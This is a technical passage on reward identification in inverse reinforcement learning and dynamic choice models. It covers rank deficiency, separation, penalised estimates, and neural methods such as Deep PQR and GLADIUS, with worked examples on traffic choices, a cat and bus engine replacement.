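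The cat's choices do have a finite maximum-likelihood estimate. The log-odds of trying the door are 0.8βθ = 0.4θ, and the cat tries it nine times in ten, so θ = (log 9)/0.4, or about 5.5. Ziebart and colleagues note that the constraints can be met if the expert's totals are also computed with the model's transition probabilities. The expert's total is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which gives the same estimate.

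### Where the likelihood is flat

For a single choice, the average log-likelihood is

ℓ(θ) = φ̂ᵀθ − log Σ_a exp φ(a)ᵀθ

where φ̂ is the average feature vector of the chosen options. Its gradient is φ̂ − φ̄, where φ̄ = Σ_a π(a)φ(a) is the average that the model predicts. The derivative of π(a) is π(a){φ(a) − φ̄}, so the second derivative is

∇²ℓ(θ) = −Σ_a π(a) φ(a){φ(a) − φ̄}ᵀ = −Cov_π(φ)

This is minus the covariance matrix of the features under the policy.

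**Theorem.** The log-likelihood of a single softmax choice is flat along v if and only if Xv = 0.

**Proof.** The curvature along v is minus the variance of φ(a)ᵀv under the policy. As with McFadden's condition, this variance is zero only if Xv = 0. Conversely, if Xv = 0, moving θ along v does not change any reward contrast, so the likelihood stays constant.

In a dynamic problem, the derivative of Q_θ(s,a) is the dynamic feature vector z(s,a), computed under π_θ. Differentiating V_θ(s₀) twice gives

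∇²ℓ(θ) = −E[Σ_t βᵗ Cov_π(z(s_t,·))]

where the expectation is over the states the agent visits under π_θ. The proof carries over with z in place of φ. If the agent can reach every state, the log-likelihood is flat along v if and only if Zv = 0.

The information matrix is the covariance matrix multiplied by N, the number of independent choices. If the information matrix is invertible, the square roots of its inverse's diagonal entries approximate the standard errors of the weights. Three problems can make these standard errors huge or undefined.

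### Exact rank deficiency

In the traffic example, the information from one evening is

[[1.43, 0.71], [0.71, 0.36]]

Multiplying this matrix by (1, −2) gives zero. A million evenings with the same options multiply every entry by a million, and the product is still zero.

### Near-deficiency

Now take a contrast matrix that passes the rank test, but only just:

X = [[1, 1], [1, 1.01]]

With y = (2, 2.01), the weights are (1, 1). An error of 0.01 in the second contrast, giving y = (2, 2.02), changes the weights to (0, 2), so the first feature no longer affects the reward.

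The singular values of X are about 2.005 and 0.005. An error in y can change θ by up to the error's length divided by the smallest singular value, which here is about 200 times the error's length. If the contrasts have independent errors with standard deviation τ, the least-squares weights have covariance matrix τ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. The standard error of each weight is then about 142τ, or 1.4 when τ = 0.01. The sum of the two weights equals the first contrast, so its standard error is only 0.01.

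More data reduces these errors, but slowly. The traveller's original menu, with the quick taxi at (1, 3), gives standard errors of 0.05 on time and 0.03 on cost after 1,000 evenings. If the taxi's features are (4, 2.1) instead, the standard errors are 0.97 and 1.88, larger than the true weights of −0.5 and −0.2. Measuring the weight on cost as precisely as with the original menu would then take about 3.3 million evenings. A better contrast requires much less data. Adding the row (1, 0) to the matrix above, with the same error τ, cuts the standard errors from about 142τ to 1.0τ and 1.2τ.

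Impatience can cause the same problem. The entries of the cat's Z are β and −β, so the information about θ is roughly proportional to β². With θ = 1, observing 1,000 hourly choices gives a standard error of 0.13 at β = 0.5 and 1.26 at β = 0.05. At β = 0, Z is exactly rank-deficient.

### Separation

An estimate can also be infinite when X has full column rank and is nowhere near deficient. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions whose single feature contrast is 1. If it picks the action with the higher feature value 9 times in 10, the estimate is θ = log 9, about 2.2. If it picks that action 10 times in 10, the likelihood is

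{1/(1 + e^(−θ))}¹⁰

which keeps rising towards 1 as θ grows and never reaches a maximum.

*On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models* (Albert and Anderson, 1984) studies when this happens. SAS's *The HPLOGISTIC Procedure*, which draws on that paper, sorts datasets into three types. Under complete separation, some weight vector ranks the chosen action strictly first in every observation. Under quasi-complete separation, the best weight vector ranks the chosen action first in every observation, but sometimes tied with another action. Under overlap, no weight vector does either, and the estimate is finite and unique if the rank is full. McFadden's axiom for conditional logit excludes both kinds of separation.

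Separation is easily mistaken for rank deficiency because the likelihood flattens as θ grows. With 10 choices out of 10, software that stops at θ = 10 reports a standard error of 47, and software that stops at θ = 20 reports about 7,000. The data still contain information about θ, because ten out of ten would happen less than 5 per cent of the time if θ were below 1.05. In a null-space direction, the data rule out no values.

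More data usually ends separation if the true weights are finite. An agent that picks the better action with probability 0.9 does so every time in about 35 per cent of records of ten choices, but in only about one in 38,000 records of a hundred choices.

If the expert is deterministic, no amount of data gives a finite estimate of θ. Cao and colleagues note that if one action is the unique best choice in a state and the others have reward 0, its reward could be any positive number, even infinity. In the softmax model, choices become deterministic as the scale of the shocks σ tends to zero, and θ/σ then tends to infinity. Feature matching fails for the same reason. If a cat never leaves the kitchen and spends a total of 2 hours there, the model's total approaches 2 only as θ grows without limit.

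The direction of θ can be uncertain too. If the traveller always takes the bus from her original menu, the bus ranks first under both the weights (1, −1) and (3, 1), so her record doesn't show whether she likes or dislikes spending money.

An available action the agent never takes causes separation only if some change in the weights makes that action less attractive without making any observed choice less likely. Giving the action its own weight always allows such a change, but shared weights often don't. This is why Rust could estimate a finite replacement cost even though Zurcher never replaced an engine at low mileage. A state the agent never visits causes a different problem, since it adds no choices to the likelihood and its missing rows can lower the rank.

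### What a penalty adds

A ridge penalty subtracts (λ/2)‖θ‖² from the log-likelihood, or adds it to half the squared error in a least-squares fit. It is equivalent to giving each weight an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ and reporting the peak of the posterior. Every direction then has curvature of at least λ, so the estimate is always finite and unique. The table shows what this does in four cases:

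| Data | λ = 1 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original menu, true weights (−0.5, −0.2) | (−0.39, −0.23) | (−0.50, −0.20) | (−0.50, −0.20) |
| Slow taxi, exact deficiency | (−0.46, −0.23) | (−0.48, −0.24) | (−0.48, −0.24) |
| Near-deficiency, y = (2, 2.02) | (0.80, 0.80) | (0.98, 1.03) | (0.04, 1.96) |
| Separation, 10 choices out of 10 | 1.63 | 7.23 | 13.51 |

As λ shrinks, the slow-taxi estimates converge, as the identified ones do, but to the minimum-norm solution. The data have no influence on the estimate in the null-space direction, so even a tiny penalty determines that component. If the prior mean is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the estimate for small λ is (−0.28, −0.64), which fits the contrasts equally well. The posterior variance in the null-space direction stays at 1/λ however many evenings the analyst observes.

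When the problem is nearly rank-deficient, a penalty reduces variance but adds bias. At λ = 0.001, changing y from (2, 2.01) to (2, 2.02) moves the estimate only from (1.00, 1.00) to (0.98, 1.03). If (2, 2.02) is exactly right, however, the true weights are (0, 2) and the estimate is badly wrong. The information in the weak direction is the squared singular value, 0.000025, and the penalty is 40 times as large.

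With separation, the size of the finite estimate depends on the penalty. Ziebart and colleagues suggest penalising the weights when small samples make the feature totals uncertain. One such penalty subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the average log-likelihood, which is equivalent to allowing the model's average for each feature to differ from the observed average by up to ε. If one option is chosen 10 times out of 10, ε = 0.05 gives θ = log 19, or about 2.9, and ε = 0.01 gives about 4.6.

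So a stable penalised estimate is not evidence that the weights are identified. EconIRL gives the same warning about IQ-Learn, which fits Q directly and derives the reward from it. Shaping does not change the part of IQ-Learn's objective that measures fit, so only the regulariser selects among the equivalent rewards. EconIRL calls that selection "a penalty preference" unless the analyst adds an identifying normalisation.

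### Which diagnostics to compute

Before fitting, the analyst should compute the rank and singular values of Z, or of X where the two have the same null space, over the covered states and actions. Singular values depend on the units of the features, so it helps to scale the columns to equal length first. The singular vector for the smallest value shows which combination of weights the data determine least well. In the near-deficient example it is about (0.71, −0.71), so the data barely distinguish raising one weight from raising the other.

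Sampling error in the transitions can hide a rank deficiency. Recomputing the singular values on growing portions of the data helps to reveal it, because a singular value that is truly zero should keep shrinking while a small positive one levels off. Approximation error needs a different check, such as refining the grid used to discretize the state. In the investment model of Rolland and colleagues, the full rank apparently came from rounding capital to a grid, so a finer grid should push the smallest singular value towards zero.

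Separation depends on which actions the agent chose, so singular values cannot detect it. A linear program can check for it by searching for a vector v that ranks the chosen action at least as high as every alternative in every observation, and strictly higher in at least one. If such a vector exists, the unpenalised estimate is infinite. In a dynamic problem, this check uses the z features computed from the estimated policy.

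Finally, the analyst should refit the model with several values of λ and several prior means, and compare both the weights and the predictions of interest across the fits. In the traffic example, changing the prior mean from (0, 0) to (1, 0) leaves the predicted reward of a longer bus ride with features (6, 3) at −3.6, but lowers the quick taxi's from −1.2 to −2.2.

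## Flexible reward models reduced to a few coefficients

So far, the analyst has had to choose the features of a linear reward before estimating its weights. A neural network can instead learn the reward as a flexible function of state and action, and the analyst can then fit a θ with only a few coefficients to that function. This way, the analyst doesn't have to assume from the start that maintenance costs, for example, rise in a straight line. The learned reward still needs an anchor, and fitting θ to it raises further problems.

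### Deep PQR

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) turns the anchor theorem into a procedure for large problems with unknown transitions. PQR stands for policy, Q and reward, the order in which the procedure estimates them.

The policy can come from any method that imitates the agent well. Geng and colleagues use AIRL without splitting its output into a reward and a shaping part, so it learns log π.

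Next comes the value of the anchor action, h(s) = Q(s,a₀), which satisfies

h(s) = r₀(s) + βE[h(s′) − log π(a₀|s′)|s,a₀]

This is the anchor equation written for Q(s,a₀) instead of V. The procedure takes every record in which the agent chose the anchor, evaluates the right-hand side at the observed next state, and trains a network to predict the result from s. It then repeats this with the updated h. For the tenant with staying as the anchor, the estimate at the low rent starts at 0 and rises through 1.066, 1.599 and 1.866 towards 2.132, the value found earlier. The log-odds then give Q for the other actions.

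Finally, since V(s′) = h(s′) − log π(a₀|s′), another network learns to predict this quantity from the current state and action. The reward is Q minus β times the prediction.

Geng and colleagues show that if the policy's estimated log-probabilities are off by at most ε, the resulting average error in the reward is at most 2ε/(1 − β). This bound is 20ε at β = 0.9 but 20,000ε at Rust's monthly β of 0.9999. Rare actions are the main danger, because estimating a probability of 0.001 as 0.002 already makes ε at least 0.69. Geng and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the estimated probabilities.

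In a test on 50,000 simulated steps with β = 0.9, a nonlinear reward, and an anchor action whose reward is zero, Deep PQR recovered the reward more accurately than a method that assumes a linear reward, a state-only AIRL, and a version of maximum-entropy learning that treats Q as the reward. To make the comparison fair, each competing method's estimated anchor reward was subtracted from its other rewards in the same state. This sets the anchor's reward to zero but doesn't remove shaping, which also changes the contrasts. Removing shaping would have required solving the anchor equation for the competing methods too.

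Their application covers 11 airlines deciding which of 1,770 city pairs to serve, with the reward for staying out of a market fixed at zero as the anchor. The five most rewarding markets for American Airlines all involve Dallas, its largest hub, which is plausible because a hub lowers the cost of adding connections. The estimated model also predicts entry better than the linear one, but predicting the recorded choices well doesn't confirm the anchor. When the authors raised the number of non-stop competitors from 5 to 9, most airlines became less likely to enter, but American became more likely to. The authors suspect that unobserved factors make some markets attractive to all airlines, so that competition looks like a benefit in the estimates, an error that an anchor doesn't correct.

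### GLADIUS

Deep PQR's repeated regressions can be unstable. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, warn that such methods can diverge even with unlimited data. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, instead trains Q by gradient descent on a single loss, the average over the data of

−log π_Q(a|s) + 1{a = a₀} · (r₀(s) + βE[V_Q(s′)|s,a₀] − Q(s,a₀))²

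Here π_Q and V_Q are the softmax policy and state value computed from Q, and 1{a = a₀} is 1 when the agent chose the anchor and 0 otherwise. The log-probability term fits Q to the observed choices but doesn't determine its level in each state. The squared term, which is the Bellman error at the anchor, fixes those levels. The true Q minimises both terms, so any Q that minimises their sum must also minimise each term. By the anchor theorem, only one Q does so in the states the agent can reach.

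The expectation inside the square is a problem because each record shows only one next state. Squaring the error for that state adds β² times the variance of V_Q(s′) on average, and more data doesn't remove this bias. GLADIUS therefore trains a second network, ζ(s,a), to predict V_Q(s′), and subtracts β²(V_Q(s′) − ζ(s,a))² from the squared error. It alternates between improving ζ and improving Q, then returns the reward Q − βζ.

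Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on simulated bus engines. Keeping an engine costs 1 per unit of mileage and replacing it costs 5, with β = 0.95. A kept engine gains 1 to 4 units of mileage with equal probability, up to a maximum of 20, and replacement resets the mileage to 1. Each simulated bus runs for 100 periods, and the learner sees 80 per cent of the buses. The table gives the average percentage error in the reward over the choices of the remaining buses:

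| Buses | Rust's estimator | GLADIUS | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 114.13 | 80.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 112.98 | 72.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 119.18 | 46.45 |

GLADIUS did at least as well as Rust's estimator, which is surprising because only Rust's estimator had the true transition probabilities and the correct linear form. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which most choices occur at mileages 1 to 5, where the network is very accurate.

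The anchor probably helped too. With 50 buses, GLADIUS estimated the replacement cost at between 4.999 and 5.002 at every mileage from 1 to 10, while Rust's estimator gave 4.812. Such precision from so little data suggests that replacement was the anchor and that GLADIUS was given the true replacement cost. If so, GLADIUS had to learn only the cost of keeping an engine, while Rust's estimator had to learn both costs.

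A replacement anchor would also make the simulation a weak test of the variance correction. The mileage after a replacement is always 1, so the true variance at the anchor is zero. If keeping were the anchor, a new engine's next mileage could range from 2 to 5, and even the true Q would have an average uncorrected squared error of 0.19.

The network does worse at mileages the data rarely reach. At mileage 10, where keeping the engine costs 10, GLADIUS estimated 13.68 from 50 buses and 9.36 from 1,000. Rust's estimator was closer, at 9.65 and 10.12, because its linear form extrapolates from low mileages. GLADIUS's errors here barely affect the average, since the manager almost never keeps an engine that old, but they would affect a forecast for a manager who did.

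Kang and colleagues also added irrelevant variables to the state. With 1,000 buses, the error was 0.52 per cent with no irrelevant variables, 1.24 per cent with 2 and 11.35 per cent with 100. Estimating transition probabilities for every combination of values of 100 such variables would be impossible, so the small loss of accuracy is the best evidence for the method.

But their convergence guarantee doesn't cover that experiment. It assumes that the network can adjust its outputs independently at all the sampled states, which requires at least as many weights as outputs. With 100 extra variables, a network with two hidden layers of ten units has roughly 1,150 weights, but the training data contain 80,000 states with two actions each, or 160,000 outputs.

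### Why the network's own weights are not identified

The guarantee assumes that the matrix of derivatives of outputs with respect to weights has full row rank. Unique weights would instead require full column rank, which is the condition on X. If a network has more weights than outputs, its matrix can't have full column rank, so some change in the weights leaves every output the same, at least to first order.

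Network weights are not unique even when the reward is known everywhere. Take a small network for the reward at mileage x:

r(x) = −max(0, x) − 2max(0, x − 3)

The reward network has two hidden units. One computes max(0, x) and has outgoing weight −1, and the other computes max(0, x − 3) and has outgoing weight −2. Listing the units in the opposite order changes the weight vector but not the reward. A layer with ten units has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, so two such layers have about 13 trillion combined orderings. The reward also stays the same if a unit's incoming weight and bias are multiplied by any positive number and its outgoing weight is divided by that number, so a continuous family of weights gives the same reward. For example, −2max(0, x − 3) equals −max(0, 2x − 6).

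Standard errors and averages of raw weights therefore have no useful meaning. If two training runs find the network above with its units in opposite orders, averaging their weights gives −3max(0, x − 1.5). At x = 1, both runs give a reward of −1, but the averaged network gives 0. The analyst should instead average or compare the rewards themselves. For this reason, EconIRL treats raw weights as implementation details and reports anchored rewards, contrasts and a θ fitted to them.

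### Fitting a line to contrasts that do not lie on one

To fit θ, stack the contrasts of the learned reward in y as before. If y is not a combination of the columns of X, no θ satisfies y = Xθ, and the analyst has to choose the one that comes closest. Let W be a diagonal matrix that gives each contrast a positive weight for its importance. The weighted squared error is

(y − Xθ)ᵀW(y − Xθ)

Setting its derivative to zero, as in ordinary least squares, gives XᵀWXθ = XᵀWy, so

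θ_W = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWy

With positive weights, the inverse exists exactly when X has full column rank. If y = Xθ for some θ, substituting it into the formula gives θ_W = θ for every W. Otherwise, θ_W generally depends on W.

Suppose the true contrast is x², the only feature is x, and the data cover x = 1, 2 and 3, so y = (1, 4, 9). With equal weights,

θ_W = (1·1 + 2·4 + 3·9)/(1 + 4 + 9) = 36/14 = 2.57

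If the agent spends most of its time at x = 1 and the analyst uses weights (8, 1, 1),

θ_W = (8·1 + 2·4 + 3·9)/(8 + 4 + 9) = 43/21 = 2.05

Both answers are unique because a single nonzero column has full rank, but full rank doesn't guarantee that the linear model is correct. At x = 10, where the true contrast is 100, the two answers predict about 26 and 20. Other weights wouldn't help much. θ_W is always a weighted average of the ratios y/x, which are 1, 2 and 3 at the three points, so the prediction at x = 10 can't exceed 30.

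Maximum likelihood also implies a choice of W. In a static choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, it weights each contrast roughly by the number of observations times p(1 − p). The fit is therefore closest where data are plentiful and the choice is uncertain, but a new policy may lead to other states. EconIRL advises checking that the projection is accurate in the states and actions that the counterfactual uses.

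The weights matter even when the true reward is linear, because the learned reward contains errors. The table projects the GLADIUS rewards for mileages 1 to 10 onto a maintenance slope and a replacement cost, whose true values are 1 and 5. One projection weights all ten mileages equally, and the other weights each mileage by the number of choices Kang and colleagues recorded there:

| GLADIUS reward | Weights | Maintenance slope | Replacement cost |
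|---|---|---|---|
| From 50 buses | Equal | 1.42 | 6.23 |
| From 50 buses | By number of choices | 1.08 | 5.11 |
| From 1,000 buses | Equal | 0.93 | 4.83 |
| From 1,000 buses | By number of choices | 0.98 | 4.98 |

Equal weights give the network's unreliable estimates at mileages 8, 9 and 10 as much influence as its accurate estimates at low mileages. Weighting by the number of choices works better here because the errors are largest where there are few data. But if the reward were curved, the same weights would hide the curve at high mileages. This is a reason to compute θ_W under several choices of W. A large difference between the results means that either the linear model or the learned reward is wrong somewhere, and plotting the contrasts against the fitted line shows where.

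### Projecting a reward that has no anchor

Comparing weights can't show whether an anchor is missing. If the learned reward contains a shaping term, y also contains that term's contrasts, and the projection includes them in the estimated preferences.

In the simulated bus problem, the true contrast of replacing an engine is x − 5. Add the shaping term with f(x) = x. Replacement leads to mileage 1 and keeping leads on average to x + 2.5, so the contrast changes by

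−0.95{1 − (x + 2.5)} = 0.95x + 1.425

The new contrast is 1.95x − 3.575, which holds at every mileage up to 16, where the cap of 20 doesn't yet matter. It is exactly linear, so every W gives the same θ with no error at all. The manager's behaviour is unchanged, but the maintenance slope has almost doubled and the replacement cost has fallen by more than a quarter. Other unanchored rewards give other answers:

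| Reward projected | Maintenance slope | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 5 |
| Shaped with f(x) = x | 1.95 | 3.58 |
| Shaped with f(x) = −x | 0.05 | 6.43 |
| log π, equal weights on mileages 1 to 10 | 1.04 | 3.07 |
| GAIL's score after a perfect match | 0 | 0 |

The log π row is the most misleading, because its slope is nearly right and an analyst who didn't know the true values could easily accept a replacement cost of 3.07.

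GAIL (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses its discriminator's score as the policy's reward during training. Once the policy matches the expert perfectly, this score is the same everywhere, so all its contrasts are zero. If X has full column rank, the projection is θ = 0, whatever the expert wanted. Before that point, the score depends on how the current policy differs from the expert, so it doesn't measure the expert's preferences either.

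IQ-Learn produces a reward that explains the behaviour. Without its penalty, it maximises the discounted log-likelihood from maximum-entropy learning, but it searches over Q instead of r, so it needs no separate policy or discriminator. Shaping does not change this likelihood, so which of the equivalent rewards IQ-Learn returns depends on its penalty, the network's starting weights or when training stops.

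This explains why IQ-Learn's error in the bus simulation stayed between 112 and 119 per cent however many buses the data covered. Kang and colleagues give a different explanation, that matching the expert's behaviour makes the Bellman errors average zero without making each of them zero. The two explanations are compatible, because IQ-Learn's Q always satisfies the Bellman equation for the reward derived from it and violates it only for the true reward. GLADIUS can enforce the equation for the true reward at the anchor because the analyst supplies the reward there.

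Behavioural cloning fits only the choice probabilities, so it leaves Q undetermined in the same way, but it is still a good way to reproduce behaviour. On three standard control tasks, Kang and colleagues found that it performed within five percentage points of GLADIUS, and better in most of the comparisons where the two methods differed. An analyst who has a good imitator but wants θ can use the imitator's policy in the anchor equation, as Deep PQR does, and then project the resulting reward.

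### Searching for the fewest features

Another way to choose among equivalent rewards is to prefer a simple one. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) do this in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, for problems that end after T periods and have rewards that can change over time. The earlier formula for the rewards that fit a policy now has a separate value function ν_t for each period:

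r_t(s,a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − βE[ν_{t+1}(s′)|s,a]

with ν_T = 0 and the other ν_t free. One of their methods looks for the reward that changes least often. It works backwards from the last period and extends each interval for as long as a single constant reward can explain the behaviour. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes.

The other method looks for the fewest features. Each period's reward r_t is a column of a matrix R. If K features generate all the rewards, then r_t = Uα_t, where U holds the features and α_t holds their weights in period t. R then has rank at most K. The smallest number of features is therefore the lowest rank that R can have as the ν_t vary. Minimising rank is computationally hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of R's singular values instead, which is a convex problem.

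Even when this gives a single R, the features and weights are not unique. For any invertible matrix A, the features UA with weights A⁻¹α_t give the same rewards. Once the analyst picks a basis U, the weights for that basis are unique because its columns are linearly independent.

The search also assumes that the agent's real reward is the one that needs the fewest features, which can be false. Suppose the cat enjoys switching rooms in the first of two hours and being in the kitchen in the second. These rewards need two features. But the cat would behave identically if it received nothing in the second hour and, in the first, received its reward for switching plus β for any action that leads to the kitchen. That version needs only one feature, a mixture of the two real ones, so a search for the lowest rank would choose it over the real reward. Over more periods, a false reward has to explain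 more behaviour, so it is harder to find one that needs fewer features than the real reward, but we still can't infer from the choices that the agent's reward is simple.

Shehab and colleagues tested the feature search on a five-by-five grid over 50 periods. The simulated agent valued a home cell and a water cell, by amounts that drifted over time. The recovered features look very similar to the true ones, but only after the authors rotated the basis towards the true features, which an analyst with real data couldn't do. The transfer test is stronger evidence because predictions don't depend on the basis. The authors used each learned reward to predict behaviour on two grids with different obstacles. The table gives the log-likelihood of the true agent's behaviour, where higher is better:

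| Source of the predictions | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Reward with the fewest features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Policy copied from the original grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Maximum-entropy reward, constant over time | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The true reward in this test really did use two features, so the preference for few features was correct by design.

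The search for the fewest changes was much less accurate with sampled behaviour. With the exact policy, it found all five changes in the reward, but it found an average of only 3.5 from a million trajectories and 1.1 from 200,000. The method allows for sampling error by accepting any reward that fits the estimated policy within a margin. This margin is wider when there is less data, so a reward with fewer changes fits. Finding few changes may therefore reflect limited data rather than a simple underlying reward.
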